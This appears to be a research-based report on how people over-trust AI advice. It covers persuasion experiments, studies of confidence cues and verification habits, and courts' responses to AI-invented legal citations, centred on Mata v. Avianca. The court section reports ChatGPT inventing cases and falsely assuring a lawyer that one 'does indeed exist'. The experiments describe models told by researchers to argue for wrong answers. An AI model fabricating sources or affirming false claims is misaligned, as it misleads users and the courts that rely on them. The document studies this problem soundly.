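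1. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated how sure they were. Each question had two possible answers. One was about whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same scale.
2. They discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text, for up to five minutes each. The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.
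3. After each conversation they answered the question again. Those in the feedback groups then learned the correct answer.
4. The first four conversations gave the advisor a track record, because it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

The questions were hard. When the researchers first tried them out on 90 students, the average score was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

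The table gives the share of participants who switched to the language model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Advisor previously always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
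| 4 | 140 adults recruited online | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned who received it. They also made persuasion harder. In the first two experiments the fifth question was one participants felt unsure about, but in the third it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their average confidence was 95%, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer.

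People clearly learned which advisor to trust when they got feedback, but showed no sign of telling the two apart without it. The gap between 48% and 38% could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad advisor.

Trusting a good advisor can also mislead people, as it did the 67% who gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. Their decision was still reasonable, because they had just learned that the advisor was right four times out of four and that two of their own four answers were wrong, even though they had felt very sure of them.

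People without feedback resisted some false claims. During the first four conversations of Experiment 3, 81% of those who disagreed with the model came to agree with it when it was right, and 48% did when it was wrong. But these doubts did not make them warier in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

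Trust in the model was high from the start. In Experiment 4, some participants talked to another person instead of a model. In the first conversation, the model persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, while human advisors persuaded 50%. A perfect record made the model more persuasive in later conversations but made little difference for the human advisors, perhaps because they often couldn't explain why the answer they were defending was right.

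Low trust did not always stop people from following advice either. In Experiment 1, participants rated the reliability of the advisor that was never right at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% switched to its answer. About 40% would have switched by chance, because they were so unsure of their own answers. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance therefore matters here too. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also defines over-reliance by what people do.

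Participants who enjoyed thinking hard were more difficult to persuade, but those who rated themselves experts in a subject were not. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

Several features of the four experiments limit how far the results apply:

- The finding about missing feedback rests on students at one American university, because everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback.
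- All five conversations took place in one sitting and concerned questions with two possible answers. People may behave differently after months of use, or on subjects such as politics where they hold strong views.
- The model was trying to persuade people of false answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot's errors are usually accidental.
- Participants were not supposed to look anything up, so the experiments measured how well people judge an argument, not how often they check one.
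- Nobody earned more for being right.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested whether paying people for accuracy changes how AI advice affects them. People with access to the advice answered more questions but were right less often. Paying them for accuracy made them more accurate when the AI was available, but it did not weaken the AI's effect on their willingness to leave a question unanswered.

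### Guessing where a model will succeed

The advisors in these experiments had a fixed success rate. An ordinary chatbot is good at some tasks and bad at others, so a user has to guess from the answers already seen how it will do on the next question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function and write it as

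b(x | x′, f).

This is a person's belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen the model's answer to question x′. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may become more confident that it can do elementary mathematics, but learn nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

A more capable model can be less useful if people guess wrongly about where it is strong. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can do arithmetic and nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. Suppose a user has one question of each type:

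- The user correctly sees that the first model can do only arithmetic, asks it that one question and gets a right answer.
- The user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, assumes it can do the easier kind too, and asks all three questions. Two answers are right and one is wrong.

If a right answer adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts α, the first model is worth 1 to this user and the second is worth 2 − α. The second is worth less whenever α is above 1, although it can answer everything the first can. A user who knew where the second model fails would ask it only the two questions it gets right, for a value of 2.

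The harm a mistake would do also determines how sure a user should be that a model will answer correctly before asking it. An answer is worth using only if its chance of being right is above α/(1 + α), where α is the harm from a mistake divided by the benefit of a right answer. Kalai's proposed scoring uses the same threshold, but here the user has to apply it. If a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the user should want at least 90% confidence.

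Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements to study how people make these guesses. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers then trained a program to predict changes in people's estimates and used it to compare people's expectations with the answers of eight models.

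When wrong answers were penalized no more than right answers were rewarded, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569. At a 99% confidence threshold it came last with 0.379, while a much smaller and weaker model came first with 0.392. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because the gap is small, the comparison used only 500 sampled pairs of questions, and GPT-4 still led at a 90% threshold. The models are also long out of date. But the calculus example does not depend on these scores, and it applies to any model whose strengths are hard to guess.

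### Do errors on easy tasks put people off?

If people expect a model to struggle with the same tasks that people find hard, its mistakes on easy tasks should bother them more than its mistakes on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 American adults, who watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them. For some participants the failures were on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex.

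Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and those who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so participants adjusted only slightly for the error rate. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. Doubts about their own ability to write good instructions may have lowered all of the participants' bids, but they seem to have undervalued the most reliable tool in particular.

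Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). The margin of error doesn't rule out a penalty of about 3 cents for errors on easy diagrams, which is as much as people deducted for two extra errors.

These results are compatible with the calculus example. Anthis's participants saw ten results arranged by difficulty, followed by a summary, so even a strange pattern was easy to spot. In Vafa's survey, people had to generalise from a single answer. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with unusual weaknesses if those weaknesses are clear, as they do with a calculator. They propose varying how easy the error pattern is to learn, which would be a better test of how people cope with a chatbot.

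### Warnings, confidence labels and sources

Few users will work out such a pattern by themselves, so designers have tried adding cues to the answers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the admissions test for American law schools, read advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. For the other groups, the researchers made one of these changes:

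- They added a standing disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information.
- They highlighted the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- They left out the final answer, so that people had to work out which option the reasoning supported.

The table covers cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Version | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
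|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Standing disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

All three changes made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but highlighting and leaving out the answer also seem to have made them reject more right advice. Highlighting prevented 18 errors for every 100 pieces of wrong advice, but caused 14 errors for every 100 pieces of right advice. If both kinds of error are equally bad, highlighting helps overall only when more than about 44% of the disputed advice is wrong, and leaving out the answer helps only when more than about 30% is wrong. Both changes could therefore do more harm than good with a model that is usually right. These estimates are rough because the decreases in how often people followed right advice were not statistically significant.

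The disclaimer did best on these questions, but it brought no significant improvement in a second task, in which people estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. None of the changes significantly improved people's final answers in either task. The disclaimer was new to the participants, who saw it four times at most. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a fixed warning, as doctors do with drug alerts.

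A confidence label can be more specific than a disclaimer, but it can mislead people if the estimate behind it is wrong. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. The researchers marked many of the answers as high or low confidence, regardless of whether they were right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the label affected people's ratings as much as the answer's correctness did.

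People also interpret a system's stated confidence differently. In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found that some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, and a user who believes that will check less.

A good cue would lead people to check wrong answers more often than right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found this pattern when the chatbot rated the uncertainty of its answer as a whole. When the ratings applied to relations within the answer, people used the links less. One participant explained that the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information.

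Linked sources make answers easier to check, but they can also make an unchecked answer more convincing. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated correct statements as more accurate when they came with citations. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites earlier work in which invented or irrelevant references also increased trust, until people looked them up. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on an answer, though some over-reliance remained.

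Asking people to answer before they see the advice is meant to make them think for themselves. Its effect is harder to measure here because Bo's and Jones's experiments both required it of everyone. It is not enough by itself, since Bo's participants still followed 56% of the plain wrong advice that contradicted their first answer. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies have found that such measures, known as cognitive forcing, make automation bias worse.

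Teaching people how a system works may not help either. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical sentences. Half first watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the others watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better but left more grammatical errors in their letters. The researchers suspect that this understanding made people trust it too much. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the experiment needs repeating with a larger group.

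Feedback had a larger effect than any of Bo's changes, although the tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. In Jones's third experiment, feedback cut the share of people who followed the advisor that was never right by 27 percentage points, from 48% to 21%. Bo's disclaimer reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 12 points, and leaving out the answer reduced it by 19. Designers usually can't provide such feedback, because a chatbot that knew the right answer could have given it to begin with.

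### How often people check

Without feedback, users have to check answers themselves, and most say they do. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. In the *Alignment Debt* survey, 84.6% of respondents said they checked AI output against other sources.

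In other surveys, people report checking much less. Ryser and colleagues cite one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In another, by the accounting firm EY, fewer than a third of users said they checked regularly. These answers may be consistent with the higher figures, since someone who checks one answer in ten can truthfully say both that they verify answers and that they rely on unchecked ones.

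*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which people seldom checked the references. ChatGPT's users checked them the most, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time. People were satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate.

The gap between 95% and 12% exaggerates how far people misreport their habits. The 95% is the share of people who say they ever check, while the 12% is how often people in a study opened a reference. Clicks also miss any checking done elsewhere, and 64.5% of those who checked in the *Alignment Debt* survey mainly used Google. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* made a fairer comparison, between the same people's reports and a record of what they did on a set task, and both showed the same pattern. People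 may therefore describe what they have just done fairly well, even if they give flattering answers to general questions about their habits.

Finding an error does not always make people more cautious. Ryser and colleagues questioned 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations. Two-thirds of those who used language models had come across one. Among users, 49% said such experiences had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss of trust and 31% a significant one. Unchanged trust may be sensible for someone who was already sceptical, or who uses the model only to shorten their own texts.

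Checking only a few answers can also be sensible if they are the ones where a mistake would do the most harm. But when Warren and colleagues asked people what prompted them to double-check, allowing several reasons, only 38.9% chose an important or high-stakes subject.

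## Invented citations in court: how one profession has responded

Courts around the world have dealt with more than two thousand cases of AI-invented material, nearly all of them after the danger was widely known. The stakes should make lawyers check carefully, since citing a court decision that doesn't exist can lead to a fine, disciplinary proceedings and public ridicule. Looking up a citation takes only a minute or two.

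### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the two-year limit. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine".

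According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, Schwartz told ChatGPT to argue his point and then asked for decisions that supported it, with requests such as "show me more cases". ChatGPT made them up. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, the names of real judges and references to other decisions, several of which were also invented. The text began by describing a claim over one man's death, then switched to another man's complaint that the airline had turned him away from an overbooked flight.

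Schwartz couldn't find the full text of *Varghese* but assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but didn't look up any of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

Avianca's lawyers then told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find them either and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca and Schwartz submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that the case "does indeed exist".

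In June 2023 Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith by standing by the cases after others questioned them. According to Legal Dive, he thought $5,000 was enough to deter other lawyers. Steptoe's *Judge Castel sanctions lawyers who submitted fake cases generated by ChatGPT* explains that the publicity was one reason he did not go further.

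### What the database counts

The software developer Simon Willison also hoped that the story would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Two years later, Willison (2025) called this hope naive. By then Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had found 116 cases in 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Charlotin keeps up to date, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. This includes false quotations from real cases and misstatements of what they decided. With a few exceptions, the database leaves out mere allegations. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives a worldwide total of 2,334 on 23 November 2026. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases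 & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British tracker, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took these American figures from Charlotin's database:

| Year | Cases | By people representing themselves | By lawyers | Fines or other payments | Disciplinary referrals |
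|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | – | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 37 | – | – | – | – |
| 2025 | 524 | 308 | 208 | 97 | 59 |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 405 | 256 | 58 | 21 |

Most of the remaining cases involved expert witnesses or judges. Invented citations are especially worrying in a judge's decision, because other courts may follow that decision.

The increase does not show that lawyers became more careless. The number of recorded cases is roughly

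N × a × h × m × r,

where N is the number of filings, a the share drafted with AI, h the share of those drafts that contain invented material, m the share of faulty drafts that reach the court uncorrected, and r the chance that someone there notices and a decision mentions it. Carelessness affects only m. If the share of filings drafted with AI rises from 2% to 20%, recorded cases rise tenfold even if everyone checks exactly as before.

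AI use has grown. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports on a Stanford study that found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. Detection has probably improved too, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for.

Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) similarly compares the 719 cases recorded at the time with the vast number of lawsuits Americans file each year. But the database can't show how many fakes nobody noticed, a point that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls "somewhat chilling[ly]" clear from the decisions.

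Researchers have a better way to measure invented citations in science. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were invented. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of randomly chosen court filings would show how many invented citations judges miss.

Recorded cases began to fall in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools. But some decisions take months to reach the database, so the recent figures will probably rise, and the true fall may be smaller than it looks. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May. Based on the latest totals, courts had issued about 1,630 such decisions by then, assuming the second quarter's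 were evenly spread.

### Why a cheap check doesn't happen

Checking a brief's 20 case citations costs $200 if each takes two minutes to look up and the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* found that GPT-5.1, since replaced by newer models, invented 6.57% of its legal citations. At that rate, if errors are independent, the chance that the brief contains at least one fake is 1 − 0.9343²⁰, or about 74%. If filing any fakes costs $5,000, checking prevents an expected loss of about $3,700 and easily passes the checking rule.

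However, a lawyer pays the $5,000 only if somebody notices the fake and the court imposes a penalty. If that happens to one faulty brief in 50, the lawyer's expected loss is $74, and checking costs more than it saves for a lawyer who cares only about fines. The check is still well worth making for the sake of everyone else, because without it the client may lose a good argument and the other side has to pay someone to search for cases that don't exist.

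Few lawyers seem to have made any such calculation. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up", so he effectively took the error rate to be zero. Some lawyers still said in 2025 that they hadn't known chatbots could invent cases. 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected their explanations from court records:

- An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief. He gave it to a paralegal and had no time to review the draft carefully.
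- A Florida lawyer working unpaid on an unfamiliar kind of appeal hired a contract paralegal. He read the draft but none of the authorities it cited.
- A Louisiana lawyer said she had checked her citations with Westlaw Precision, without realising that this research product also used AI.

Lawyers most often blamed their assistants. Their accounts may be selective because they were hoping for leniency, but delegation does make invented citations easier to miss. A lawyer who receives a draft from a trusted colleague may not know that a chatbot wrote it and makes LoDuca's mistake of judging it by the colleague's record.

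Small firms are heavily represented among those caught. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers. This doesn't prove small firms are more careless, because they also make up much of the profession. But a lawyer working alone has nobody else to read a draft, and may not be able to afford the best research services.

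Only 34 of the 114 decisions named the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six and Lexis's in three. Westlaw and Lexis sell databases of real cases, and their AI products search these before writing an answer. This makes a wholly invented case less likely, but the model can still misread what it finds. Magesh and colleagues tested such products in 2024 and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library. The products have changed since, so those rates may be out of date.

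Legal technology suppliers gave lawyers some reason to expect better. Charlotin compared the suppliers' past and present advertising and found that most had overstated how well their products prevented hallucinations and later backtracked (beSpacific, *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, 2026). Courts sometimes excuse lawyers who trusted a specialist service. According to Charlotin, a federal court in California declined in January 2026 to punish a lawyer whose filing included a non-existent case from Bloomberg Law.

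### Certificates and disclosure

American lawyers were already responsible for their citations before chatbots existed. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal arguments. A doctor's signature on a dictated note similarly makes the doctor responsible for software errors. Rule 11 also covers people who represent themselves in court.

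Some judges have added standing orders, which apply to every case before them, and some courts require lawyers to label anything they produced with AI, which helps judges decide which briefs to check. Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) quotes the legal journalist Joe Patrice, who expects such rules to become useless because nearly every brief will carry the label as AI spreads through ordinary office software.

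The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a different rule, which would have required everyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The court dropped the idea after several of the 13 public comments pointed out that the rules already required accuracy, and posted a reminder on its website instead.

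In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed the state's rules so that filings must verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This avoids Patrice's objection because the requirement covers the citations, not the software. It may also remind some filers to check. However, a person who signs without reading can sign this too, and Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand AI's unreliability and then file a faulty brief anyway. The Florida rule is too new to have clear results. A fair test would compare random samples of filings from before and after the change, both in Florida and in a state without such a rule.

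### Bigger fines, but for fewer people

The largest penalties have become much larger since *Mata*. In March 2026 a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. In another case, a judge barred a California lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

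Courts were less likely to make offenders pay in 2026, according to Langham's figures, although she describes a continuing crackdown. Courts imposed a fine or other payment in 19% of the American cases from 2025 and 9% of those from the first seven months of 2026. The payments were most often between $1,000 and $5,000. Disciplinary referrals fell from 11% to 3%. Lawyers' share of the cases barely changed, so it doesn't explain the drop. However, some of the 2026 cases may still have been awaiting a penalty.

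People without lawyers usually get a warning. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found no big fines for them in New York's state courts. The leniency is understandable because many can't afford a lawyer or a legal database. But they account for about 60% of American cases, and neither professional training nor the threat of losing a licence can influence them.

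Lawyers can't rely on consistent treatment either. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which the majority of a panel of the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, only reminded a lawyer to take care. A dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of errors. When a New York lawyer who had cited 23 fake cases told an appeals court that 90% of his citations were accurate, the court still imposed a $5,000 sanction for the fake ones, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

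In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit ruled on a brief by Heather Hersh, a lawyer who was appealing sanctions imposed on a colleague. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026) lists 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in the brief. Hersh blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not admit using AI until the court asked her directly. The court ordered her to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if she had been candid. It also said ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse.

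Rewarding candour is sensible, because a lawyer who quickly withdraws a fake saves everyone else from searching for it. It is harder to tell whether fines deter anyone. Cases multiplied for more than two years after *Mata*, but they might have multiplied faster without it. The fall in 2026 came after larger penalties and more warnings, but also after better models, so their effects can't be separated using the database. A few lawyers were certainly not deterred by their own experience. Pfefferkorn found five who appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts caught four times in 30 days.

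### Software that checks citations

Automatic checkers address the problem more directly by making citations take almost no effort to check. The simplest kind looks up each citation in a database and reports any that don't exist. Charlotin, who built a checker called PelAIkan, reports that it found at least two hallucinations in a Kansas case where the court had not established whether a brief contained invented material. This one result, reported by the tool's maker, shows that a court can overlook fakes, but not how often the tool misses them or flags real cases.

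A database lookup catches an invented case such as *Varghese*. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for something it never decided passes this standard check and may even survive a quick skim. Elrod observes that false quotations and misstatements from real cases now often replace fake cases, which were easier to recognise. Checkers that only confirm a case exists may therefore become less useful as models improve. Princeton CITP adds that newer models cite more cases per document, including more obscure ones that take longer to verify.

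Legal database publishers have also had to guard against invented cases. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his own as a warning, and Westlaw and Lexis both initially loaded its text with working links, some of which led to other fakes. Within days they replaced the text with an image. They now put a notice above decisions that discuss invented citations and try not to link those citations. UNC Law Library found that by June 2026 only one other court, the Fifth Circuit, had cited *Varghese*, and it described the case as a fake. This is encouraging, though *Varghese* is so notorious that few judges would have mistaken it for a real case.

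*How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (Lawyer Ex Machina, 2026) reports another proposal, which would require anyone who cites an unpublished case to attach a copy. A Texas lawyer adopted a stricter rule in his own office after his law clerk used AI without telling him. His staff must now give him a printout of every case they cite, with the relevant passage marked. This makes false quotations and fake cases easy to spot, provided the printout comes from a real database and not from ChatGPT, as the copies that Castel ordered in *Mata* did.
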